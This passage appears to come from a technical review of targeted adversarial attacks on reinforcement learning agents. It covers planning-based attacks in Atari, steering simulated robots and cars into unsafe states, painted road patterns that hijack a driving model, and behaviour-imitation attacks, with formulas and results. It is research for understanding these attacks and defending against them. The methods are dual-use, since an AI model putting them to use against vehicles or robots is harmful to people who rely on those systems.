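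Only step 3 requires access to the victim's network. The prediction model learns from recorded play how the game works and needs no information about the agent.

### Planning by the cross-entropy method

The attacker cannot check every sequence. Pong has six actions, so there are about $10^{31}$ sequences of 40 steps. Lin and colleagues search them with the cross-entropy method, which samples sequences at random and gradually concentrates on the promising ones:

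1. Assign a probability to each action at each future step, and sample 2,000 sequences from these probabilities.
2. Predict where each sequence leads, and rank the sequences by how close they come to the target.
3. Keep the best 400 and reset the probabilities to match how often each action occurs in them.
4. Repeat for five rounds, then use the closest sequence from the last round.

Suppose all six actions are equally likely at first, so about 333 of the 2,000 sequences begin with each one. If 200 of the best 400 begin with "left", the probability of "left" at the first step rises from one sixth to one half in the next round.

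The usual version of the method updates the probabilities for each step separately, so it can lose information about which actions belong together. If half of the best sequences pass a wall on the left and half on the right, "left" and "right" each have a probability of one half at every step, and most of the new sequences run into the wall. Later rounds may settle on one side, but five rounds leave little time for this.

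The search is also far too slow for a game running in real time. Five rounds of 2,000 sequences, each 40 steps long, require 400,000 predicted frames before the agent makes a move.

### Why the attacker replans at every step

A fixed plan works only if the agent takes every planned action. If each forced action succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ of them in a row succeed with probability $p^n$:

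| Success rate per action | 10 actions | 40 actions | 120 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 30% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.2% |

A 95% success rate is excellent for a targeted attack on single images but too low to carry out a fixed plan of 40 steps reliably, because after the first failure the agent is no longer in the state that the rest of the plan depends on.

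Replanning helps because the attacker can start again from wherever the agent is. Suppose the target is 38 moves away, the attacker has 40 steps, and a failed action only wastes a step. The attacker can fail twice and still get the agent to the target. If each action succeeds 95% of the time, the attack succeeds 68% of the time instead of 13%. If the target is 36 moves away, the attack succeeds 95% of the time.

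Replanning also limits prediction errors. A small mistake in the first predicted frame affects every later one, so a prediction 40 steps ahead may be poor. When the agent is five steps from the target, the attacker needs to predict only five frames.

Replanning can't reverse a lost life or help when no time remains. The planner also doesn't account for which actions are easy to force, so it may repeatedly select an action that no small perturbation can produce, even if another route would be almost as short.

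### The Atari test

Lin and colleagues tested the enchanting attack on the same DQN and A3C agents and five Atari games as their timed attack. They chose targets at random to avoid hand-picking convenient ones. They let the agent play to a certain point, saved the game, took $H$ random actions and recorded the resulting state as the target. Then they restored the saved game and ran the attack. They used ten starting points, spread evenly over a game of average length, and nine values of $H$ from 1 to 120 steps.

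For horizons below 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q\*bert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command. The researchers expected longer horizons to be harder in every game. The paper's abstract gives the 70% figure but omits the horizon limit and the two games with weaker results.

If all 40 actions had to succeed, a 70% success rate would mean that the perturbations forced the right action 99.1% of the time. The real rate could be much lower, because random targets can be reached despite many failed perturbations. Random moves tend to cancel out, so a character that takes 40 random steps in open space ends up only about six steps from where it started, and the attacker has 40 steps to cover that distance.

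Each success rate is probably based on a small number of attempts. If Lin and colleagues made one attempt from each starting point, they made ten for each combination of agent, game and horizon. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

It is also unclear how close to the target the agent had to come. An attempt counted as a success if the $L_2$ distance between the final screen and the target, divided by the image resolution, was at most 1. Two 84 by 84 frames with pixel values from 0 to 1 are at most 84 apart, so dividing by 84 or more would make every attempt a success. Some attempts failed, so the pixel values were presumably on another scale, such as 0 to 255. On that scale, if a two-pixel ball in Pong is in the wrong place and differs from the background by 150 levels, that error alone gives 3.6 after dividing by 84, and the attempt fails. Dividing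 by the number of pixels instead gives only 0.04, which is negligible.

Lin and colleagues do not report how often an unattacked agent ended up within the tolerance. The screen can hardly change in one step whatever the agent does, so the attack may have contributed little to some of the successes at short horizons.

### Random enemies and rare targets

Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker results in Seaquest and Chopper Command to the games' random enemies, which made the video predictions less accurate. If an enemy may enter from the left or the right, a model that predicts a single future frame can't predict both. The planner then ranks action sequences by screens that will never appear. The enemies are also part of the target image, so if they move differently on the second run, the attempt may count as a failure even when the agent is in exactly the right place.

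A better video model would fix only part of this, since the attacker doesn't control the enemies. Measuring distance only by what matters to the attacker, such as the position of the agent's submarine, would be a fairer test in these games.

The test also leaves out the targets that a real attacker would be most likely to want. Random actions from a point in normal play mostly lead to ordinary states, while an attacker may want the one collision that a trained agent has learned to avoid. Such a target would probably be harder to reach for several reasons:

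- Few random sequences lead to a rare state. If only one in a thousand does, the first 2,000 samples contain about two of them, and the other 398 sequences that the planner keeps may point in the wrong direction.
- A prediction model that has learned from normal play has seen few disasters, so it may predict them badly.
- A trained agent usually has a strong preference against the actions that cause a disaster, so forcing them may take larger perturbations.

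### Continuous control

*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) proposes a two-step attack on robots with continuous actions. The attacker first trains a dynamics model, which predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. The attacker then uses this model to find perturbations that bring the robot closer to a chosen failure state, without having to plan a list of separate moves.

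They tested the attack in simulation on a cart balancing a pole, a swimming fish, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The attack reduced the agents' performance and drove them into unsafe states much more effectively and efficiently than attacks without a dynamics model.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, whose co-authors include Weng, extended the approach to teams of agents. For a single agent, their attack solves this problem at every step:

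$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon}\ d\big(f(s_t,\ \pi(s_t+\delta)),\ s_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the dynamics model, $s_{\text{fail}}$ is the failure state, and $d$ measures the distance between two states. The policy $\pi$ receives the false observation $s_t+\delta$, but the dynamics model receives the true state $s_t$, so the perturbation can lower the loss only by changing the action. Every part of the formula is differentiable, so the attacker can use PGD, backpropagating through the dynamics model and the policy to the observation.

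For example, suppose a cart is at position $s$, and its policy steers it toward 0 with the action $a = -2(s+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the error an attacker adds to the position reading. At each step the cart moves by a tenth of the action. The attacker wants the cart at position 1 and can change the reading by at most 0.5.

The best perturbation is always $\delta = -0.5$. A cart at 0 then appears to be at −0.5, so the policy pushes it right, to 0.1. The next two steps take it to 0.18 and 0.244, and after ten steps it is at 0.446. The cart never gets past 0.5, because there the false reading would be 0 and the policy would stop pushing. To bring the cart close to position 1, the attacker needs a budget of 1.

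The example shows that the attacker's budget can make a target state unreachable, however much time the attacker has. The policy keeps correcting errors that appear in its observations, so the attacker can steer the agent only into states it would enter under some allowed sequence of false observations.

The formula of Pham and colleagues also looks only one step ahead. This takes much less computation than searching through sequences, but it fails if the agent has to move away from the target first. For instance, an underpowered car may have to reverse up one slope to gather enough speed to climb the other. An attacker who minimised the distance to the hilltop at every step would never make it reverse. The enchanting attack can find such a detour if its horizon is long enough.

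### Choosing a failure state from data

The attacker may not know which joint angles and speeds constitute failure. Pham and colleagues therefore let the attacker find a failure state in the data collected to train the dynamics model. They use the state that followed the recorded transition with the lowest reward. On simulated robots, this worked at least as well as a failure state defined by an expert.

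The data came from the trained policy, which provided examples of normal behaviour, and from a policy that acted at random. Without the random policy's examples, the model might have been accurate only in normal operation.

The model did not have to be very accurate. Pham and colleagues attacked a four-legged robot whose legs were controlled by separate agents. The attack was about as strong with a model trained on 200,000 transitions in a single pass as with one trained on a million transitions for 100 passes. In one run, perturbing the observations of a single agent made the robot flip over after 440 steps.

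This result is encouraging for attackers, but Pham and colleagues judged attacks by how much they reduced the team's reward. The reward fell by a factor of up to eight or nine. A crude model may be enough to make a robot fall, since it can fall in many ways. Moving it to one exact position probably requires a better model, because an error in any direction would make it miss that position.

### Aiming for an unsafe region

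Many attackers would accept any state in which a car is off the road or a robot is moving too fast. Targeting a region of states is easier than targeting a single state, and recent work has focused on regions.

Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn rewards while respecting limits such as a maximum speed. These limits provide a convenient way to define a target region. Jiang, Liu and Kong trained adversarial models on reversed safety constraints, so that the states the agent was supposed to avoid became the attacker's goal. This method requires the attacker to know the constraints.

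*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to cause driving failures over several steps. At each step, the adversary sees the true observation and picks an action, and a gradient attack then looks for a perturbation within an $L_\infty$ budget that makes the driving agent take that action. Once trained, the adversary can choose an action immediately, whereas the enchanting attack has to search through thousands of sequences. But the rewards used in training determine the adversary's goal, so it has to be retrained for a new one, while the enchanting attack can switch targets at any moment.

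Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, removed the need to know the constraints or the victim's network. Their attacker has only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, as well as an environment with the same task and rewards, and prepares the attack like this:

1. Train a dynamics model on the recorded episodes.
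2. Train a substitute agent to earn rewards in the environment.
3. Train a third network to give a low score to states from the recordings and a high score to states that the substitute visits.
4. Continue training the substitute, with a penalty for visiting states that score highly, and then update the scores.

The idea is that a state is probably unsafe if a reward-seeking agent often enters it and the safe agent never does. During the attack, PGD searches for the perturbation that maximizes the score of the substitute's next state. The attacker adds this perturbation to the real agent's observation and relies on its effect transferring from the substitute to the real agent.

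Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four simulated car and drone tasks and on one map in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per episode at the largest budget they show for each task.

| Task | What counts as unsafe | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| DroneCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 0.16 | 54.82 |
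| CarRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | Driving above 10 km/h | 0.01 | 11.93 |

Episodes in the first four tasks last at most 300 steps, so the attack kept the CarRun and DroneRun agents unsafe most of the time. The MetaDrive figure is much less impressive because its episodes can last 1,001 steps, but the MetaDrive agent still earned almost as much reward as usual.

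The attack did more harm than random perturbations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. It did less harm in the other three, which were CarRun and DroneRun at smaller budgets. On DroneRun with a budget of 0.10, it caused about 66 unsafe steps per episode, while random noise caused about 129 in a smaller test. Noise may cause more unsafe steps there because the unsafe region is easy to enter by accident.

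Fan and colleagues found that the attack typically caused about as many unsafe steps when it used recordings of a different agent trained on the same task as when it used recordings of the victim. Keeping the victim's recordings secret therefore gives little protection if someone else has published recordings of the same task.

They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its policy receives 130 numbers, of which 128 summarise the camera image and two give the robot's speed and rate of turn. With a budget of 0.1 per number, the attack made the robot leave the track in 17 of 19 segments of up to 300 steps, typically after 93 steps. The robot never left the track in 20 segments without an attack or in five with random perturbations. Two simpler attacks with the same access made it leave in 10 of 25 segments.

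This is strong evidence that an attacker can drive a real robot into an unsafe region without seeing its network, but weaker evidence that an attacker can steer it to a designated state, because the robot could leave the track anywhere and on either side. The attacker changed the numbers after the robot's software had processed the image, which requires access to that software. Fan and colleagues did not try an attack through the camera itself.

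### Lines painted on the road

An attacker who can't reach the agent's software may still be able to place an object in view of its camera. The perturbation then has to stay the same throughout, so the attacker can't replan when the agent fails to respond as expected. But the agent sees the object from a different angle at every step, and the attacker can optimise a single pattern for a series of these views.

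In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on roads in CARLA, a driving simulator. Most of their attacks were meant to cause a crash or push the car out of its lane. What they call a hijacking attack succeeded only if the car took the attacker's route through a junction without any collision or other infraction.

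The victim was a network that had learned to drive by imitating people. It receives a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and outputs the steering, acceleration and braking. To hijack it, Boloor and colleagues did the following:

1. Give the car the command for the attacker's route, and record its steering angles $\Theta_{\text{target}}$.
2. Restore the original command.
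3. Paint lines on the road, run the simulation and record the new steering angles $\Theta_\delta$.
4. Adjust the lines to minimise the difference, $\|\Theta_\delta - \Theta_{\text{target}}\|_1$.

They had to run the simulator to find out what a pattern did, so they did not use gradients. Because each run took 20 to 40 seconds, they chose each new pattern by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to estimate which untested pattern is most promising.

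| Original route | Attacker's route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight | 25.9% |
| Left | Straight | 23.7% |
| Straight | Right | 14.8% |
| Left | Right | 14.3% |
| Right | Left | 1.4% |
| Straight | Left | 0.0% |

The hijacking rates are probably the share of simulation runs during the search that ended in a hijacking, since Boloor and colleagues report infractions that way in their comparison of crash attacks. If so, a rate of 1.4% means that most patterns failed, but an attacker can keep the ones that worked. The rates don't show how reliably the best pattern works when the car arrives at a slightly different speed or in different light, which is what matters to the attacker.

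The hijacking attack also matches steering angles rather than positions, but a car that steers the same way and drives faster takes a different path. Boloor and colleagues had seen that painted lines can change the car's speed as well as its steering, so a loss based on position might have been more reliable for hijacking.

To find out why painted lines work, they examined one of their crash attacks. The car should have turned right, with a steering value of +0.58, but the lines changed this to −0.18, a slight left turn. They traced the network's strongest internal responses back to the image and found that the lines had produced responses similar to those a kerb produces in an ordinary left turn. They suspect that the network mistook the lines for a kerb and steered away from it. This would also explain why such a simple pattern can cause a particular manoeuvre, since it only has to resemble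 something that already makes the network turn.

### One pattern for a chosen end state

In a hijacking attack, the attacker has to specify how the car should steer along the way. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, let the attacker specify only where the car should end up. Their victim was a reinforcement learning agent in CarRacing, a simple game that shows the car and the road from above. They placed a rectangle of 25 by 30 pixels at a fixed point beside the road and looked for a grey pattern $\Delta$ that would lead the car to a target within $T = 25$ steps:

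$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|o_t - o_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

Here $o_t$ is the view at step $t$ without the pattern, and $o_{\text{target}}$ is an image of the desired end state. The policy receives the view with the pattern in it. Because the loss adds up the distances at all 25 steps, it is lower when the car reaches the target early and stays there, but it can't fall to zero because the car always starts some distance away.

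The optimiser improves the pattern over 1,000 rounds. In each round, it drives the same stretch of road again:

1. Calculate where the rectangle appears in the current view, and bend the pattern to fit.
2. Replace that part of the view with the pattern, and let the policy choose an action.
3. Use a learned dynamics model to predict the next view, and add its squared distance from the target to the loss.
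4. After 25 steps, adjust the pattern by following the gradient of the total loss.

The attacker needs the dynamics model because they cannot compute gradients through the game itself. Buddareddygari and colleagues trained the model on drives in which they added random noise to the agent's actions. The noise matters because a successful attack takes the car to places it would never normally go, such as the grass beside the road, and the model has to predict what happens there.

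As printed, the algorithm takes each new view from the game and uses the model to predict only one step ahead. This prevents the model's errors from building up over 25 steps. But most of the gradient then reflects how an action changes the next view, so the optimiser may miss actions that help only later.

### Three driving scenarios

Buddareddygari and colleagues tested the attack in three scenarios, where the agent would normally go straight, turn left or turn right, with one target image for each. In each scenario, they compared the optimised patterns with ten random ones. The action error is the mean squared difference from the agent's normal actions, and the last column gives the change in reward over the 25 steps.

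| Scenario | Pattern | Action error | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Random | 0.064 | 0% |
| Straight | Optimised | 0.126 | −17.70% |
| Left turn | Random | 0.069 | 0% |
| Left turn | Optimised | 0.138 | −32.26% |
| Right turn | Random | 0.046 | −10.72% |
| Right turn | Optimised | 0.062 | −32.15% |

Neither measure shows whether the car reached its target, but its paths deviated from the normal route and ended near the target in all three scenarios. The car's final orientation matched the target less closely than its position did. On the straight road, the target image showed the car completely off the road to the right, but the attacked car only turned right and ended partly off the road.

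Buddareddygari and colleagues also assume that the attacker has the agent's complete network and knows how the car responds to its controls. They optimised each pattern for only one starting situation. When they moved the pattern on the straight road, it worked at least as well closer to the track but lost much of its effect farther away, where part of it was out of view.

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.9, which barely restricts the pattern. The pattern replaces the pixels underneath it, so $\epsilon$ limits the pattern's brightness rather than how much it changes the scene. Negative values turn black, so each pixel can have any brightness from 0 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. The pattern is easy to see, although a driver might take it for an advertisement. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.1 forces the pattern to be almost black. On the straight road, this raised the average loss from 0.076 to 0.090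 and reduced the action error to 0.064, the same as for a random pattern.

The time limit also has to suit the target. Extending it from 25 to 30 steps raised the loss slightly, to 0.078, because the pattern went out of view before the end. A fixed object can influence the car only while in view, so the attacker has to choose a target that the car can reach in that time, or one where it will stay without further interference.

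Buddareddygari and colleagues controlled the end state more precisely than Boloor and colleagues did, but they relied on much more knowledge of the victim and a much simpler simulator. Boloor and colleagues used a realistic camera view and needed only the ability to run the driving network in a simulator. Neither group tested its attack on a real road, where dirt, shadows and other traffic could change what the camera sees.

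An attacker could also change the physics of the environment instead of the agent's observations. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) searched for changes that would make an agent fail in a chosen way, such as a one-legged hopping robot turning over or a car driving off the road into obstacles. It measured success by the $L_2$ distance between the agent's state after a set number of steps and the target state. A search guided by reinforcement learning came closer to the target than random search. Because the agent's observations remain accurate, a defence that only looks for falsified observations would not detect this kind of attack.

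## Making an agent follow another goal or policy

The enchanting attack brings an agent to one chosen state, but an attacker may want to control how the agent behaves throughout. Yamabe and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a recommendation system to keep promoting certain products, a goal that has no final state.

An attacker can specify behaviour with a reward or with a policy. A reward $r^A$ defines what the attacker wants the agent to achieve, but not how. For example, a reward of 1 in the target state and 0 everywhere else expresses the aim of the enchanting attack. A target policy $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$ specifies what the agent should do in every state, and an attack is behaviour-targeted if it makes the victim act as that policy would. An attacker who has only a reward can train an ordinary agent on it and use the resulting policy as the target. But that policy may rely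 on actions that no small perturbation can force the victim to take, even if the victim could get the same reward in another way.

### Policy induction during training

The earliest attack of this kind interferes while the agent is still learning. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a DQN agent as it learned to play Pong. After each move, DQN adjusts its estimate $Q(s_t, a_t)$ towards

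$$y_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, a')$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is an older copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes at intervals. The attacker can change the game's frames but not its score, and so can falsify $s_{t+1}$ but not $r_{t+1}$. The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, only its input format, its reward function and roughly how often it refreshes the copy.

Before the victim starts learning, the attacker trains a separate DQN on the attacker's own reward and sets up a replica of the victim with random weights. The attack then repeats these steps:

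1. Observe the victim's last state, action and reward, and the new state $s_{t+1}$.
2. Find the action that the attacker's DQN would take in $s_{t+1}$.
3. Use FGSM or JSMA to find a perturbation that makes the replica rate this action highest.
4. Train the replica on the same experience, including the perturbation.
5. Show the victim the perturbed state.

If the perturbation transfers, the victim usually takes the attacker's action, and its training target also depends on that action's value.

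Behzadan and Munir first checked that such perturbations exist throughout training. On 100 random observations, JSMA always made the network prefer a different, randomly chosen action, however long the network had trained. FGSM's success rate with a fixed perturbation budget fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 observations. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected a second network, but the conditions favoured transfer because the two networks had similar designs and had learned from the same stored experience.

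In the full attack, the attacker's reward was the negative of the game score. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) reports that the attacked agent's results fell below those of an unattacked agent at 12 epochs of training, and that the attacked agent kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

Losing at Pong is a poor test of policy induction, because almost any serious disruption would make the agent lose. The victim also still receives its true rewards. If the attacker's action loses a point, training lowers the value of that action, so the attacker has to keep overcoming what the victim learns. Behzadan and Munir did not report how the agent played once the perturbations stopped, so it is unclear whether the agent had learned the attacker's policy or the attacker was forcing each move.

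Later attacks on training had similar aims. Yamabe and colleagues describe TrojDRL (2020), a backdoor attack that alters states during training to steer the agent towards a chosen policy, and VA2C-P (2021), which requires no knowledge of how the environment works.

### A perturbation network for a new reward

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, gave a finished agent a new goal without changing its weights. They placed a second network, $g_\theta$, in front of the victim. This network receives the observation $x$ and outputs a perturbation, so the victim computes

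$$Q_\phi\big(x + g_\theta(x)\big)$$

They treated the two networks as one new DQN and trained it on the attacker's reward in the usual way, but kept the victim's weights $\phi$ fixed and adjusted only $\theta$. The attacker needs the victim's gradients during this training, but afterwards each perturbation takes only one pass through $g_\theta$.

Tretschk and colleagues attacked eight DQN agents that played Pong well, three from OpenAI's public collection and five they had trained themselves. The new reward gave one point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen, whether or not the opponent returned it. This is a better test of the attack than making the agent lose, because an agent that only makes mistakes doesn't send the ball anywhere in particular.

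In 40,000 frames without an attack, the victims hit the middle about 100 times while trying to win. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents trained from the start to aim there.

The perturbations were larger than those in the first Atari attacks. Tretschk and colleagues give the budget as $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, but they multiply this by the 28,224 pixels in the stacked frames to get an $L_2$ limit of 2.8. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, would change each pixel by about four brightness levels. Tretschk and colleagues describe the changes as visible but too small to disturb a human player. With larger budgets, the results varied more between agents, perhaps because training became unstable.

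They also tested a simpler attack, adapted from Behzadan and Munir, in which one DQN chooses an action and FGSM tries to make the attacked agent take it. Against their own five agents, this attack forced the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time and earned about as much of the new reward as the perturbation network did. Against OpenAI's agents, which had trained for 200 million frames instead of 80 million, it forced the chosen action only 49% to 61% of the time and earned far less, while the perturbation network still worked.

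One possible reason is that the perturbation network learns to earn the reward using the actions it can get from this particular victim. But FGSM takes only one step, and a stronger method such as the C&W attack might have forced more of the actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much this matters. A drawback of the perturbation network is that preparing it is much like training a new agent, and the attacker has to start again for a new goal or an updated victim.

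### One mask per action

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, found a way to change the goal without any new training. Their attack prepares one fixed perturbation, or mask, for each action $a$. Given a set $D$ of recorded observations, it looks for the mask within the budget that makes the victim most likely to take that action on average:

$$\delta_a = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\pi(a \mid x + \delta)\big]$$

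At each step, the attacker runs their own policy on the true observation to get an action, then adds that action's mask to the observation. An Atari game with 18 actions needs at most 18 masks. These don't depend on the attacker's policy, so the attacker can switch policies at any time without changing the masks.

The attack works in what Hussenot and colleagues call the read-only setting, where the attacker can change each new observation but not the agent's internal representation of its surroundings. An attacker therefore cannot rewrite the earlier frames in an Atari agent's memory. Hussenot and colleagues showed on Atari games that constant masks can take control of an agent, not just lower its score.

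According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), preparing universal perturbations such as these takes tens to thousands of passes through the network. Yamabe and colleagues add that the preparation takes a lot of computation when there are many actions. A robot with continuous actions has infinitely many, so the attacker could prepare perturbations for only some of them.

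### Learning the goal from preferences

Some behaviour is easier to recognise than to write down as a reward. *RAT* (2024) therefore lets the attacker specify the goal by comparing examples. The attacker sees two short clips of an agent, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and picks the one closer to the behaviour they want. Preference-based reinforcement learning usually assumes that these choices depend on the total reward $\hat{r}$ in each clip:

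$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat{r}(\sigma^0)} + e^{\hat{r}(\sigma^1)}}$$

For example, if the totals are 2 for the first clip and 3 for the second, the predicted probability that the attacker prefers the second is 73%. The algorithm adjusts $\hat{r}$ until these predictions match the recorded choices well.

RAT then trains an "intention policy" to earn this reward and serve as an example of the wanted behaviour. At the same time, it trains an adversary to find perturbations that make the victim act like the intention policy. A weighting function sets how much each state counts in the adversary's training.

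The main alternatives to RAT were two other attacks that use reinforcement learning. SA-RL trains a network to output the false observation directly. PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues, learns only how to change the victim's action probabilities and uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that produces that change. Both were designed to lower the victim's reward, but an attacker can train either one on a different reward.

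For a fair comparison, every attack used the same settings for learning the reward. The experiments also included versions of SA-RL and PA-AD that received the true reward for the attacker's task. An attack succeeded if the object the robot was handling ended up close enough to the attacker's chosen position. RAT was better than the existing attacks at producing the chosen behaviour. In a further test, RAT attacked simulated robots controlled by Decision Transformers, which predict actions from a record of past events much as a language model predicts words. The attack led the robots into behaviour that people preferred.

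In the main comparison, a script chose between clips. A real attacker would have to choose by hand, and Yamabe and colleagues estimate that RAT usually needs thousands of labelled examples. They also object that RAT requires white-box access to the victim and has to solve three optimisation problems at once.

### The state-adversarial decision problem

All of these attacks on finished agents fit one mathematical description, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). Yamabe and colleagues write it as

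$$M = (S, A, R, B, p, \gamma)$$

An ordinary decision problem has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The attack adds $B(s)$, the set of false states that the attacker may show when the true state is $s$. With an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, $B(s)$ contains every $\hat{s}$ with $\|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$.

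The attacker's rule for choosing a false state is the adversarial policy $\nu(\hat{s} \mid s)$. The victim applies its own policy $\pi$ to whatever it sees, so its behaviour under attack is the combination of the two:

$$(\pi \circ \nu)(a \mid s) = \sum_{\hat{s}} \nu(\hat{s} \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid \hat{s})$$

Suppose a robot in a corridor of numbered squares moves right with probability 0.9 when it sees that it is on square 3, and with probability 0.2 when it sees square 4. If the robot is on square 3 and the attacker shows it square 4 half the time, it moves right with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. The attacker can produce any probability between 0.2 and 0.9 by varying how often the robot sees square 4. If these are the only squares the attacker may show, no attack can make the robot move left every time.

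### Making the victim part of the environment

A behaviour-targeted attacker looks for the $\nu$ that brings $\pi \circ \nu$ as close as possible to $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$. This resembles imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy recorded behaviour. But imitation learning normally adjusts the policy that acts. Here that policy is $\pi \circ \nu$, which includes the victim's network, and a black-box attacker can't compute that network's gradients.

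Yamabe and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the victim as part of the environment. In their new decision problem $\hat{M}$, the agent is the adversary, and its action is the false observation $\hat{s}$. The victim's reaction is simply part of what happens next:

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

In the corridor, the adversary only has to discover that showing the robot square 4 when it is on square 3 usually sends it left. It can learn this by trial and error, just as an ordinary agent learns what a joystick does without seeing the game's code.

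The adversary also needs a reward for making the victim behave like the target policy. Yamabe and colleagues assume that the difference between the two can be written as

$$D(\pi \circ \nu, \pi_{\text{tgt}}) = \max_d \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi \circ \nu}\big[g(d(s,a,s'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{tgt}}}\big[f(d(s,a,s'))\big] \Big)$$

Here $d$ is a discriminator, a function that scores each step to tell the victim's behaviour from the target policy's, $f$ is a convex function and $g$ a concave one. Many imitation learning methods use measures of this form. If $d^*$ is the best discriminator, the reward for an allowed false observation is

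$$\hat{R}(s, \hat{s}, s') = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(d^*(s,a,s')) \mid s, \hat{s}, s'\big]$$

where the average is over the actions the victim could have taken. False observations outside $B(s)$ earn a large penalty. The theorem then states that

$$\arg\min_\nu\, D(\pi \circ \nu, \pi_{\text{tgt}}) = \arg\max_\nu\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{M}}\big[\hat{R}(s, \hat{s}, s')\big]$$

The perturbations that make the victim act most like the target policy also earn the most reward in the new problem. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for them, because it needs only the result of each false observation and no information about how the victim's network works.

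The theorem is slightly too strong as stated, because the best discriminator depends on $\nu$ and the proof treats it as fixed. If the attack could make the victim match the target policy perfectly, the best discriminator could give every step the same score, and then even bad adversaries would earn the same reward as good ones. This does little harm in practice, since the algorithm keeps retraining the discriminator as the adversary improves. The equivalence holds when the reward stays fixed, as in SA-RL with the attacker's reward function.

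### The Behaviour Imitation Attack

The attack based on this theorem is the Behaviour Imitation Attack (BIA). It needs recordings of the behaviour the attacker wants, but no reward function. The version based on GAIL, a well-known imitation learning method, works like this:

1. Let the adversary's network choose a false observation for the current state, and move it into $B(s)$ if it is outside.
2. Show it to the victim, let the victim act, and record the state and action.
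3. After a batch of steps, train the discriminator to give high values to the victim's state-action pairs and low values to those in the recordings.
4. Reward the adversary with $-\log D(s,a)$, where $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's output. This is large when the victim's behaviour looks like the recordings.
5. Update the adversary by reinforcement learning, and repeat.

(The printed algorithm has a minus sign in step 3 where the formula has a plus. It would train the discriminator to give high values to both.)

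In the no-box version, the discriminator compares pairs of successive states instead of state-action pairs, so the attacker does not need to see the victim's actions. The attacker must still interact with the victim, because the adversary learns from how the state changes when it feeds the victim false observations. In practice, this probably requires a copy of the victim in a simulator.

### Results on a simulated robot arm

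Yamabe and colleagues tested BIA in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each observation has 39 numbers and each action has four. The researchers paired tasks with their opposites, such as opening and closing a window, then trained a victim on one task and tried to make it do the other. The opposite task has its own reward function, so lowering the victim's reward would not be enough for the attack to succeed.

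The attacker could change each standardised number by up to $\epsilon = 0.3$ and had 20 recorded episodes of the wanted behaviour. The alternative, targeted PGD, uses the victim's gradients and the target policy itself to search at each step for the false observation that brings the victim's action closest to the target policy's. The table gives the mean reward for the attacker's task over 50 episodes. Rows are named after that task, so the "window-close" row is for a victim that had learned to open the window. The last column gives the share of episodes in which black-box BIA completed the task.

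| Attacker's task | Target policy | Targeted PGD | SA-RL | BIA, black-box | BIA, no-box | Random noise | BIA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| window-close | 4,543 | 1,666 | 4,505 | 3,962 | 4,036 | 947 | 72% |
| window-open | 4,508 | 515 | 506 | 566 | 557 | 322 | 12% |
| drawer-close | 4,868 | 2,891 | 4,658 | 4,760 | 4,626 | 1,069 | 100% |
| drawer-open | 4,713 | 953 | 1,499 | 1,556 | 1,445 | 841 | 0% |
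| faucet-close | 4,754 | 1,092 | 3,409 | 3,316 | 3,041 | 897 | 68% |
| faucet-open | 4,544 | 2,541 | 1,448 | 3,031 | 2,718 | 1,372 | 12% |
| handle-press-side | 4,546 | 1,994 | 4,625 | 4,631 | 4,627 | 1,865 | 100% |
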